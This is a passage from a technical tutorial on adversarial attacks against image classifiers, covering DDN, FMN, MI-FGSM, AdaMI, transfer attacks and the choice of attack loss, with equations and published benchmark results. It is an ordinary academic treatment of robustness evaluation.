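The attack starts from the original picture with ε₀ = 1 and repeats the following steps K times.

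1. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss at the current picture.
2. Divide g by its own ℓ2 length, so that it has length 1, and multiply it by the step size α.
3. Add the result to the current perturbation.
4. Check the label of the picture from which this step started. If it was wrong, multiply the norm by 1 − γ. If it was right, multiply the norm by 1 + γ.
5. Rescale the new perturbation so that its length is exactly the new norm.
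6. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. In their experiments, Rony and colleagues also round it to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary image file.

In symbols, one pass is

v = δ_{k−1} + α · g/‖g‖₂,

ε_k = (1 − γ)ε_{k−1} if the label was wrong, (1 + γ)ε_{k−1} if it was right,

x_k = clip( x + ε_k · v/‖v‖₂ ).

At the end DDN returns the misclassified picture with the smallest perturbation among all those it visited.

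Step 2 divides the gradient by its length because the cross-entropy of a confidently classified picture starts near zero and can grow by several orders of magnitude during the search. Without this division, no single step size would suit the whole run. Step 4 depends only on the label, so the size of the loss has no effect on the norm. Step 5 also stretches perturbations that are too short, which the projection in PGD does not do.

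Once the direction has settled, the norm alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One reduction and one increase together multiply the norm by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². At γ = 0.05, this lowers it by 0.25% every two steps, so the search becomes finer as it nears the boundary.

DDN sets no maximum perturbation. If the network keeps giving the right label, the norm keeps growing until the range of valid pixel values stops it. But DDN does fix five other settings before the search:

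- the starting norm, 1
- the factor γ, 0.05
- the number of steps K, which was 100, 300 or 1,000 in the original experiments
- the step size, which falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve
- the loss, cross-entropy

### How γ depends on the number of steps

Rony and colleagues chose γ by asking how small a perturbation the attack might ever have to find. In an ordinary image file the smallest possible change is one brightness step in one pixel value, which has a norm of 1/255. Because DDN rounds, it only has to get below 1.5/255, or 3/510. If all K steps reduce the norm, this requires

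ε₀(1 − γ)^K < 3/510,

and therefore

γ > 1 − (3/(510·ε₀))^(1/K).

With ε₀ = 1 and K = 100, the right-hand side is 0.0501, which they round to 0.05. (With γ at exactly 0.05, a hundred reductions end at 0.00592, a hair above 3/510, which is 0.00588.)

The value 0.05 is therefore tied to a run of about 100 steps. A run of another length calls for another γ, and keeping the default limits the norms that a short run can reach:

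| K | γ required by the formula | Norm after K reductions at γ = 0.05 | Norm after K increases at γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.077 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0059 | 132 |

DDN sets no maximum perturbation, but a short run still limits how large the norm can get, as the last column shows. With 20 steps and the default γ, the norm can't exceed 2.7.

Raising γ lets a short run cover a wider range of norms but makes the result coarser. When the norm alternates around the boundary at γ = 0.23, each pair of steps changes it by about 5%, compared with 0.25% at the default of 0.05. For long runs the formula allows a smaller γ, about 0.005 at 1,000 steps, but Rony and colleagues used 0.05 throughout.

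### A 20-step run that cannot succeed

On the two-pixel classifier the gradient points straight at the boundary from the start, so DDN has only the norm to find. The original picture has the right label, so the first step raises the norm to 1.05. The picture at that distance is misclassified, and the norm then falls by 5% at every step. After 20 steps it is

1.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.396.

The run returns 0.396 as the size of the smallest perturbation, although the true distance is 0.268. An evaluator who reads the resulting curve at ε = 0.3 wrongly counts the picture as robust. With more steps, the norm first drops below the true distance at step 28. By step 51, the smallest adversarial perturbation found is within 0.1% of the true distance.

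The same arithmetic applies to a real network. On a small undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, DDN found a median perturbation of 0.133 with 100 steps. At γ = 0.05, reducing the norm from 1 to 0.133 takes 40 consecutive reductions. Apart from what clipping and rounding remove, a 20-step run can't get below about 0.396, three times the median.

The classifier labels 85.5% of the test pictures correctly. A 20-step run would also give a robust accuracy of about 85.5% at ε = 0.25, because the perturbation norm can't shrink that far in 20 steps. The 100-step run shows that the true value there is at most about 50%. Better gradients wouldn't help, because the starting norm, γ and K determine how small the norm can get. At the usual ε of 0.5, this limit does no harm by itself, since the norm can fall below 0.5 before the run ends.

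Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, ran DDN with its default starting norm and γ at both 20 and 100 steps. Their mean perturbation on an undefended CIFAR-10 network was 0.63 at 20 steps and 0.21 at 100. On an ImageNet network it was 1.18 and 0.43. They also measured how often the attack succeeded within a given size. Converted to robust accuracy among the pictures that each network labelled correctly at the start, their results are:

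| Network | ε (ℓ2) | DDN, 20 steps | DDN, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 30% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 26% | 2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 95% | 3% |

The ImageNet network looks almost perfectly robust at 20 steps and almost completely vulnerable at 100. The lower limit of 0.396 can't fully explain these differences, because every ε in the table is larger. A 20-step run also has less time to find a good direction.

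Twenty steps were nevertheless enough on ImageNet for *boundary projection*, an attack by Zhang and colleagues that moves outwards from the original picture until the label changes, then follows the boundary towards a shorter perturbation. It does not have to work down from a large starting norm. With 20 steps it left 4% of the ImageNet pictures robust at ε = 1, and its mean perturbation of 0.35 was smaller than DDN's after 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues were comparing their own attack with DDN's default settings, but the result shows that the number of steps an attack needs depends on its update rules.

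Rounding also has a large effect on ImageNet, where a small perturbation spreads over so many pixel values that most of the changes are less than one brightness level. Boundary projection's mean perturbation was 1.44 when it rounded the image only at the end of a 20-step run, and 0.41 when it rounded after every step, which let later steps compensate.

On MNIST, DDN succeeded on 82% of pictures with 20 steps and on all of them with 100. On an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues had trained with DDN examples, the same increase in steps raised the success rate from 29% to 100%. The mean perturbation also rose, from 1.68 to 2.38, because it covers only successful attacks and the 20-step run had succeeded only on the easier pictures. Comparing the means alone would therefore make the 20-step attack look stronger.

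### Results against the Carlini-Wagner attack

With 100 steps or more, DDN gives results close to those of the full Carlini-Wagner search at a small fraction of the cost. Rony and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 pictures from each dataset. For runs limited to 100 steps, they first tuned the Carlini-Wagner learning rate and C for each dataset, while DDN kept its defaults. The table gives the median ℓ2 perturbation on undefended networks, with the better of two Carlini-Wagner arrangements in the column for short runs:

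| Dataset | DDN, 100 gradients | DDN, 1,000 gradients | Carlini-Wagner, at most 100 gradients | Carlini-Wagner, full search (gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4506 | 1.4342 | 1.6405 | 1.4121 (54,007) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1333 | 0.1317 | 0.1541 | 0.1453 (36,009) |
| ImageNet | 0.3227 | 0.3188 | 0.9587 | 0.3980 (21,309) |

On CIFAR-10, DDN's median perturbation after 100 gradients is 8% smaller than Carlini-Wagner's after about 36,000. On MNIST, Carlini-Wagner's median is still smaller even when DDN takes 1,000 steps, but by less than 2%.

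The order of the attacks also depends on the network. Rony and colleagues ran both attacks, together with DeepFool, on undefended networks and on networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to be robust. DeepFool treats the network as linear, jumps to where the boundary would then lie, and repeats until the label changes. Each entry below is the robust accuracy according to one attack, and the last column keeps the smallest perturbation that any of the three found for each picture:

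| Network | ε (ℓ2) | Carlini-Wagner | DDN, 1,000 steps | DeepFool | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.5 | 42.1% | 45.2% | 81.8% | 40.8% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 1.5 | 73.0% | 69.9% | 93.1% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.5 | 57.1% | 56.9% | 64.7% | 56.1% |

DDN did better than Carlini-Wagner on the robust MNIST network, with a median perturbation of 1.90 against 2.11, but worse on the undefended one. Carlini-Wagner also did better on a larger undefended CIFAR-10 network, with a median of 0.127 against 0.137 for DDN, the reverse of the earlier CIFAR-10 result. DeepFool did much worse on the robust MNIST network. On the ImageNet network in the previous table, however, its median of 0.266 was smaller than DDN's and took only 41 gradients, though it failed on 1.5% of pictures.

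In every row of the table, the combined figure is lower than the best single attack's, so each attack missed adversarial examples that another found.

### How FMN changes the search

DDN works only with the ℓ2 norm. It rescales every perturbation to a set length, which is a problem under other norms, especially those that favour changes to a few pixel values. The clearest example is the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many values have changed, because multiplying a perturbation by a constant does not change that count.

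*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended DDN's separation of direction and norm to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Its attack, FMN, uses projection as PGD does, which never stretches a perturbation. For ℓ0, the projection keeps only the largest entries, as many as the current norm allows.

FMN also needs no starting norm. Until it has found a first error, it estimates the distance to the boundary at every step:

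ε_k = ‖δ_{k−1}‖_p + L/‖∇L‖_q.

Here L is the margin loss with its sign reversed, and p is the norm of the attack. The q norm of the gradient measures how fast L can fall per unit of perturbation, where q is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack. If the network were linear, the fraction would be the exact remaining distance. On the two-pixel classifier, it correctly gives 0.6/√5 under ℓ2 and 0.6/3 under ℓ∞, so FMN avoids DDN's long descent from a norm of 1.

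After the first misclassification, FMN adjusts the perturbation norm much as DDN does. If the current image is misclassified, FMN multiplies the norm by 1 − γ_k and caps the result at the norm of the smallest successful perturbation so far. If the image is classified correctly, it multiplies the norm by 1 + γ_k. The factor γ_k shrinks during the run, so the adjustments become finer. An evaluator can also start FMN from a misclassified image, and FMN then first runs a ten-step binary search to find a point near the decision boundary.

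### What FMN still presets

FMN removes one of DDN's five settings, the starting norm, and turns γ into a schedule with an initial and a final value. The evaluator still has to fix the others:

| Setting | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of perturbation size | Initial C and number of values to try | Starting norm and γ | Initial and final γ |
| Number of steps | Steps for each value of C | K | K |
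| Step size | Learning rate | From 1 to 0.01 | Initial and final step size |
| Loss | Logit difference, cut off at zero | Cross-entropy | Logit difference |

The initial step size depends heavily on the norm. Pintor and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, but from 10 to 1,000 for ℓ∞. FMN scales the gradient to an ℓ2 length of 1 under every norm, and a step of that length changes each pixel very little.

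To see how much the settings matter, Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times on every picture with different settings or starting points. They then reported the median perturbation in two ways: with the best run for each picture, and with the one setting that worked best for the whole dataset. These are their ℓ2 results for five networks, with the result for separate settings before the result for a common one:

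| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.49 / 1.63 | 1.46 / 1.47 | 1.41 / 1.61 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 4.22 / 5.15 | 1.71 / 2.01 | 1.23 / 1.42 |
| MNIST, trained for provable robustness | no result | 0.79 / 1.15 | 0.94 / 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.67 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra data | 0.74 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.74 |

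Carlini-Wagner depends strongly on its settings on both CIFAR-10 networks, even though it searches for C automatically. Pintor and colleagues describe FMN as the attack least sensitive to its settings because, across all norms, it gives the smallest perturbation more often than its rivals when all images share the same settings. The ℓ2 figures support a narrower claim, that FMN usually finds the smallest perturbation when each image has its own settings. But moving to shared settings worsens DDN's results less than FMN's on four of these five networks.

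The figures for the robust MNIST network also show how far DDN was from the smallest perturbation. With one common setting, FMN's median perturbation size is 1.42, so robust accuracy at ε = 1.5 is below 50%. Rony and colleagues had measured 69.9% with DDN, only about 3 points lower than with Carlini-Wagner, and 67.3% with three attacks combined. The two groups may have used different samples of 1,000 images, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 17 points.

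On the MNIST network trained for provable robustness, DDN finds smaller perturbations than FMN. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder FMN's first steps. A large starting norm may help DDN here by moving it away from the flat region immediately.

DDN and FMN also performed similarly under ℓ2 in later tests. Cinà and colleagues gave every attack a budget of 2,000 queries, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. They scored each attack by how close its curve came to one built from the smallest perturbation that any attack had found for each picture. DDN ranked first under ℓ2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, scoring 92.9% on CIFAR-10 against 90.8% for FMN. No version of Carlini-Wagner reached the top five, but Cinà and colleagues had to shorten its usual search for C to stay within the query budget. Rony and Pintor both worked on this benchmark,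 so it isn't independent of either DDN or FMN.

FMN's estimate of the distance to the boundary seems to affect speed more than the final result. In preliminary tests by Mura and colleagues, it saved queries early on but barely changed the outcome, so they left it out of HO-FMN, their version of FMN that chooses the loss, optimizer and step-size schedule for each model. The number of steps still matters. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, DDN came within 10% of its 1,000-step result after 12 steps on the undefended MNIST network, but needed 474 on the one trained for provable robustness. FMN needed 16 and 190 steps on the same two networks.

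## Choosing the number and size of steps, with MI-FGSM as the example

DDN and FMN change the perturbation size as they search. In a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator sets ε first, then chooses the number and size of the steps. These choices depend on each other. For example, three steps of 0.05 on the two-pixel classifier reached only 0.15, half the limit of 0.3.

MI-FGSM, the *momentum iterative fast gradient sign method*, avoids this failure by setting the step size to ε divided by the number of steps. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, designed it mainly to fool models the attacker cannot inspect. It won both attack contests in a 2017 competition at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

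### How the attack works

MI-FGSM takes a model, an image and the image's label, along with a perturbation budget ε, a number of steps T (called K in earlier sections) and a decay factor μ.

1. Set the step size to α = ε/T. Start from the original picture, with an accumulated direction g of zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, normally cross-entropy, at the current picture.
3. Divide the gradient by its ℓ1 norm.
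4. Multiply g by μ and add the scaled gradient.
5. Move every pixel value up or down by α, following the sign of its entry in g.
6. Repeat from step 2 until T steps are complete.

In symbols,

g_{t+1} = μ·g_t + ∇J(x_t, y) / ‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁,

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}),

where J is the loss. The division in step 3 is there because the size of the gradient varies from step to step, and a single large gradient could otherwise dominate the sum. For an ℓ2 limit, step 5 moves the picture a distance α along g instead of using signs.

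The decay factor μ controls the weight given to earlier gradients. With μ = 0, the attack uses only the current gradient and becomes iterative FGSM. With μ = 1, it adds up all the gradients so far with equal weight. Suppose the scaled gradient entries for one pixel value are 3, 2 and −1 in the first three steps, in arbitrary units. Iterative FGSM moves the value up, up and down. With μ = 1, the accumulated entries are 3, 5 and 4, so MI-FGSM moves it up three times. With μ = 0.1, they are 3, 2.3 and −0.77, so the third step still moves it down. With only one step (T = 1), there are no earlier gradients and the attack is plain FGSM.

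### How α = ε/T limits each pixel

T steps of size ε/T can't carry a pixel value further than ε, so MI-FGSM stays inside the allowed set without projection. But the formula leaves no distance to spare. A pixel value reaches the limit only if all T steps go the same way, and if r of them go the other way, it ends at

ε(1 − 2r/T).

With ε = 16 on the scale of 255 brightness steps and T = 10, each step is 1.6. A pixel value that takes nine steps up and one down ends at 12.8, because the wrong step costs 1.6 and so does the step that undoes it. Other values of T give these results:

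| T | Step size | End point after one reversed step | End point after two reversed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 15.2 | 14.4 |

Taking more steps helps if the number of reversals stays the same. If a tenth of the steps go the wrong way whatever T is, the value always ends at 12.8. If the direction is random at every step, taking more steps reduces the typical distance from the start, which is ε/√T, or about 5.1 at T = 10 and 3.6 at T = 20.

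Momentum prevents some reversals, so under this formula it also tends to make the perturbation larger. Dong and colleagues measured the similarity of successive perturbations on one model and found that their direction was more stable in MI-FGSM than in iterative FGSM. They add that this stability increases the perturbation's ℓ2 norm.

The formula also prevents an evaluator from changing T during a run. Halfway through a ten-step run at ε = 16, no pixel value can have moved more than 8, so stopping there tests a smaller perturbation budget. Continuing past step 10 could push the image past the limit. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, object that adversarial examples for different step counts therefore can't be produced progressively during one run. Trying 10, 20 and 40 steps takes three runs and 70 gradients,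 whereas one 40-step run would be enough if the step size didn't depend on T.

### A larger step with projection

The alternative is to use a step larger than ε/T with projection, as PGD does. With ε = 16, T = 10 and α = 4, a pixel's perturbation can reach the limit in four steps, leaving six. If step 5 goes in the opposite direction, the perturbation drops to 12, and step 6 returns it to 16. A single reversed step would leave the perturbation below 16 only if it were the last one.

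Large steps make the search coarser. If the most damaging change to some pixel value is 6, steps of 4 can only alternate between 4 and 8. At α = 32, twice the limit, every step with a nonzero direction moves each value to one end of its range, skipping everything in between. Setting α = 1.6 and T = 40 keeps the steps small and allows a total distance of 64, but it requires four times as many gradient computations as the original ten steps.

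With projection, the step size α no longer follows from ε and T, so it becomes another preset. Later attacks such as Croce and Hein's APGD adjust it during the run instead.

### Transfer from one model to another

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker uses a source model's gradients to compute an adversarial example, then tries it on a target model whose gradients are unavailable. This can work because models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries. The target's accuracy on such examples is still an upper bound on its robust accuracy, though usually a much looser one than a direct attack gives.

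Dong and colleagues tested transfer among seven ImageNet models, using 1,000 images that all seven labelled correctly. Four of the models were undefended. The other three had gone through *ensemble adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples made on other models, as well as on the model itself, to the training data. The attacks used ε = 16, four times the ImageNet limit that is now customary, with ten steps and μ = 1. For examples made on Inception v3, the success rates were:

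| Target model | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the source) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Even the best transfer result here overestimates robustness. Inception v4 has a robust accuracy of 51.2% against MI-FGSM examples made on Inception v3, but only 0.1% when the same attack uses Inception v4's gradients.

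To choose μ, Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and found that transfer to the other undefended models peaked near 1.0. They don't explain why transfer falls above 1, but one possible reason is that these values give earlier gradients more weight than later ones. At μ = 2, the first gradient has a weight of 512 in the tenth step, while the other nine have a combined weight of 511. If the gradients are of similar size, the attack mostly follows its first gradient, as FGSM does.

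### Why more steps can reduce transfer

Iterative FGSM beats FGSM on the attacked model, but its examples usually transfer less well. In the results that Dong and colleagues report for single source models, FGSM transferred better in 22 of the 24 pairs of different source and target models. When they increased the number of steps from 1 to 10 with Inception v3 as the source, the transfer rate of iterative FGSM gradually fell, while that of MI-FGSM stayed high.

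"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" attributes the drop in transfer to the longer search overfitting the source model. Two models' decision boundaries are similar overall, but each model has small regions of error that the other lacks. FGSM takes one large step along the first gradient and cannot refine its direction. An attack with ten steps can steer into a region where only the source model errs, so the example fools the source but not the target. Momentum makes this less likely because the accumulated direction changes slowly.

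Experiments with several source models support this account. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three undefended models, attacked the average, and tested the result on the fourth:

| Target model | FGSM | Iterative FGSM, 10 steps | MI-FGSM, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
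| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

Iterative FGSM now transfers better than FGSM to every target. An error found in only one model is less useful when the attack has to fool the average of three models, so the extra steps are more likely to find errors that a fourth model shares.

Smaller perturbations could also explain some of the fall in transfer. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16. Iterative FGSM loses some of that distance whenever a pixel value's update reverses direction, and if the direction is noisy, it loses more as T grows. Dong and colleagues mention the larger ℓ2 norm as another possible reason for MI-FGSM's success, but they didn't test it separately from overfitting. Comparing the attacks at equal ℓ2 norm would separate the two effects.

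### A test that changes two settings at once

An evaluator who sets the step size with α = ε/T can't change α, ε or T alone. Raising ε with T fixed makes the steps longer, and raising T with ε fixed makes them shorter.

To study the effect of ε, Dong and colleagues raised it from 1 to 40 and kept α at 1, so the number of steps also grew from 1 to 40. On the attacked model, Inception v3, both iterative attacks soon reached a 100% success rate, while FGSM became less successful at large ε. When the examples were transferred to ResNet-152, the success rates of all three attacks rose roughly in proportion to ε, and MI-FGSM's rose fastest. They concluded that MI-FGSM needs a smaller perturbation to reach a given transfer rate.

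At any single ε, the comparison between MI-FGSM and iterative FGSM is fair because both take the same number of steps. The slopes are harder to interpret because ε and T grow together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ε. Extra steps reduced the transfer of iterative FGSM when ε stayed at 16, and they may have limited its improvement here as well.

In the NIPS competition, where the organizers set ε between 4 and 16, the same team did the opposite. In the contest for attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label, they used 40 steps when ε was below 8 and 20 steps otherwise. The 40-step version attacked two source models and the 20-step version attacked five, so they needed 80 and 100 single-model gradients per picture, respectively. Running time may have influenced this choice as much as ε did.

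### Why success on undefended models doesn't justify T

Ten steps were enough to fool Inception v3 on all 1,000 images, but this is almost no evidence about whether ten steps are enough for a robust model. Once an attack succeeds on every image, a better attack can't score higher, so this test can't show whether 1,000 steps would work better than 10. The perturbation budget was also large, four times the 4/255 at which Doldo and colleagues typically needed only three steps to fool an undefended network.

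On an undefended model, the boundary is usually so close that the attack can waste much of the allowed distance and still cross it. On a robust model, it may have to use nearly all of it. The two-pixel classifier, whose boundary lies at 0.2 under ℓ∞, shows the difference. With ε = 0.21, both pixel values must move almost as far as they can. A linear classifier gives them no reason to reverse, but a curved boundary could make the second value take one wrong step. In a ten-step run that value then ends 0.168 from its start, the logit gap is

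0.6 − (2 × 0.21 + 0.168) = 0.012,

and the label is still right. With 20 steps the value ends at 0.189, the gap is −0.009, and the attack succeeds. At ε = 0.8, one wrong step would make no difference to either run. The inputs that PGD missed in the tests by Tjeng and colleagues tended to be borderline cases like this one.

The 2017 tests on adversarially trained models don't settle the question either. Dong and colleagues called these the most robust ImageNet models they knew of, but iterative FGSM and MI-FGSM both succeeded more than 99% of the time in 20 steps against averages of six models, two of them adversarially trained. As with Inception v3, both success rates are too close to 100% for a useful comparison.

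### More steps against robust targets

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested how transfer attacks fare against newer robust models. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and ran MI-FGSM and eight other transfer attacks for 10, 20 and 50 steps at ε = 16/255. For MI-FGSM with undefended source models, the success rates on five of the targets were:

| Target model | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
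|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 88.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 10.5% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 12.4% | 13.4% | 14.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained | 4.4% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.6% |

Taking five times as many steps raises the success rate by about two points on the smaller robust models and by almost nothing on the two large ones. The other attacks behave similarly. One of the nine uses a single perturbation for all pictures, and its results on the robust models did not change with the number of steps. The remaining eight, and a further attack that exploits a network's skip connections, were each run against nine robust targets. Going from 10 steps to 50 changed their success rates by between −0.9 and +2.7 points. The rate fell in 24 of the 81 combinations of attack and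 target, mostly on the strongest models.

In these runs, Djilani and colleagues kept a software default step size of 2/255 instead of MI-FGSM's original one, so the steps did not shrink as their number grew. At ε = 16/255, ten steps can cover 1.25 times the allowed distance and 50 can cover 6.25 times. A pixel that moves in the opposite direction for one of ten steps therefore still ends at the 16/255 limit, unless that step is the last. The gains from 10 to 50 steps reflect both the extra gradients and the extra distance. They don't contradict the 2017 result that more steps hurt iterative FGSM, because that attack had no momentum and its steps became shorter as their number grew.

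The default also makes comparisons across ε awkward. Ten steps of 2/255 can cover five times the allowed distance at ε = 4/255, but only 1.25 times at 16/255. The success rate of MI-FGSM on the robust ResNet-50 still rose from 1.5% to 10.5% between those two budgets.

The transfer attack made only small gains on the robust models, even though they have many adversarial examples left to find. At ε = 4/255, AutoAttack, which uses the target's own gradients, succeeded on 43.8% of pictures for a robust ResNet-50, while MI-FGSM succeeded on 1.7% by transfer. With 50 steps and a perturbation four times as large, MI-FGSM's success rate on that model rose only to 13.3%.

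The source model affects attack success far more than T does. Djilani and colleagues compared two source models with the same architecture, one undefended and one robust, at ε = 4/255. With ten steps of MI-FGSM, switching to the robust source raised success from 0.5% to 8.9% on Swin-L and from 1.0% to 12.4% on the robust ResNet-18, but lowered it from 51.6% to 16.0% on an undefended ResNet-50. They found that robust models' gradients align more closely with each other than with those of undefended models. An evaluator who kept the undefended source and only added steps would have missed most of the improvement.

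Step counts are also a poor measure of computation when attacks do different amounts of work per step. Ten steps of MI-FGSM take 10 calls to the model. Ten steps of VMI-FGSM, a variant that also samples gradients at nearby points, take 60, and ten steps of Admix, which mixes other pictures into the input, take 150.

### Saving computation inside each step

The usual way to reduce the computation an iterative attack needs is to take fewer steps. Hou and colleagues tested this on image classifiers for three datasets, measuring computation relative to a 20-step run. MI-FGSM was stronger than PGD and iterative FGSM, but it weakened sharply when they cut the number of steps.

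One proposal is instead to save part of the work within each step. As an attack proceeds, the image and the values passed between the network's layers change less and less. In an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the values entering the seventeenth layer changed by 47% at the first measured step and by 12% three steps later. For the first layer, the changes were 1.2% and 0.7%. The changes were much smaller in an adversarially trained network.

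The Spiking-PGD attack compares each layer's input with its input at the previous step. If the relative change is below a threshold ρ, the attack reuses the layer's old output; otherwise it recomputes the output. Reuse would normally cut off the gradient, because the old output does not depend on the new input, so the attack manually passes an approximate gradient back through the layer. The backward pass therefore still requires some computation even where the forward pass reuses an output.

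Spiking-PGD reduced accuracy more than the three ordinary attacks on all three datasets for the same amount of computation, measured as the share of full operations carried out. Its advantage was greatest when little computation was available. It was also greater at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255, because smaller perturbations change the layers' values less.

Hou and colleagues also prove that the best schedule of layer-by-layer computation is at least as good as the best early stop. This follows because stopping early is itself one such schedule, in which every layer runs in full up to some step and none runs afterwards. The proof doesn't show that a threshold finds the best schedule. They apply the threshold only to the change between neighbouring steps, so a series of small changes could add up without ever triggering a new computation. The evaluator still has to choose T and must also choose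 ρ.

### Replacing the sign step

A sign step has the same size whether the accumulated direction is strong or close to zero. With α = 1.6, a pixel value whose best change is 4 can only hop between 3.2 and 4.8. AdaMI, which Tao and colleagues published in December 2025, keeps MI-FGSM's accumulated direction g but scales each entry by its recent size:

v_{t+1} = β·v_t + (1 − β)·g_{t+1}²,

x_{t+1} = Proj( x_t + α_t · g_{t+1}/√v_{t+1} ).

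The attack applies these formulas to each pixel value separately, so v is a running average of the squared entries of g. If β = 0, the fraction is the sign of g and the update direction is the same as in MI-FGSM. Suppose instead that β = 0.9, v has settled at 25 for some pixel value, and that pixel value's entry in g then falls from 5 to −1. MI-FGSM would take a full step back. In AdaMI, v becomes 22.6, so the step back is only about a fifth of α_t.

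The step size α_t = α/√t depends on the number of steps taken so far and not on the total T, so an evaluator can stop or continue at any point. However, AdaMI needs projection. At β = 0.9, for example, its first step is 3.2 times α.

Tao and colleagues compared AdaMI with MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 8/255, with ten steps and a ResNet-34 as the source. Both attacks succeeded against the source on every image. AdaMI transferred better to all seven targets in their main comparison, by 0.4 to 4.3 points. On Inception v3 it reached 38.4%, against 36.8% for MI-FGSM and 20.6% for iterative FGSM, so most of the improvement over iterative FGSM came from momentum. A difference of one or two points is about the sampling error in a single rate from 1,000 images, although AdaMI's lead on all seven targets is some evidence that it transfers better. The comparison also favours AdaMI slightly,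 because its designers tuned β by grid search and left MI-FGSM at its standard settings. They note that MI-FGSM may do better when T is small, because its steps are larger.

They also prove that AdaMI converges to the highest loss in the allowed set if the loss is concave there and the weight on past gradients shrinks over time. They argue that concavity is a reasonable assumption for such a small set, but Mądry and colleagues found many local maxima, which is evidence against concavity. Also, the theorem is about the average of all the pictures visited during the run, while the attack returns the last one.

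## Choosing the loss, and how MultiTargeted uses several

MI-FGSM and AdaMI change how an attack uses its gradients, but both normally compute those gradients from cross-entropy. On some networks, using another loss lowers the measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points at the same ε and step count.

### Three losses and their gradients

Most gradient attacks use cross-entropy, the margin loss or a more recent relative of the margin loss called DLR. Cross-entropy equals −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true class y. Its gradient with respect to the picture is

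Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ · ∇(zᵢ − z_y).

A step along this gradient moves the picture towards every wrong class at once, each in proportion to its probability pᵢ. The gradient of the margin loss is

∇(z_j − z_y),

where j is the wrong class with the highest logit at the current picture. Only one rival counts at any step, though it can change from one step to the next.

Croce and Hein proposed the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) loss in 2020. Let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ be the three highest logits in order. Then

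DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The numerator with its minus sign is the margin loss, so DLR is also positive exactly when the classifier errs. While the label is right, it lies between −1 and 0. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because with the second-highest the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified picture. The loss therefore needs at least three classes. While the label is right, its gradient is

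[ ∇z₍₂₎ − (1 − r)∇z_y − r∇z₍₃₎ ] / (z_y − z₍₃₎), with r = (z_y − z₍₂₎)/(z_y − z₍₃₎).

Close to the decision boundary, r is near 0 and the gradient of DLR points in the same direction as that of the margin loss. When the true-class logit is far above the next two and those two are nearly equal, r is near 1. The gradient then mostly separates the second-largest logit from the third and does little to lower the true-class logit.

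Adding the same constant to every logit changes none of these losses. Multiplying every logit by a positive number s doesn't change any label either, but it affects the losses differently:

| Loss | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Changes, but not in proportion to s | Size and direction can both change |
| Margin loss | Multiplied by s | Multiplied by s, same direction |
| DLR | Unchanged | Unchanged |

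The direction of the cross-entropy gradient depends on s because the probabilities do. Suppose two wrong classes have logits of 3 and 2. Cross-entropy gives them 73% and 27% of the weight. If all logits are ten times as large, the leading class gets more than 99.99%, and cross-entropy follows almost the same direction as the margin loss. If all logits are a tenth as large, the weights are 52% and 48%.

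### When large logits hide the gradient

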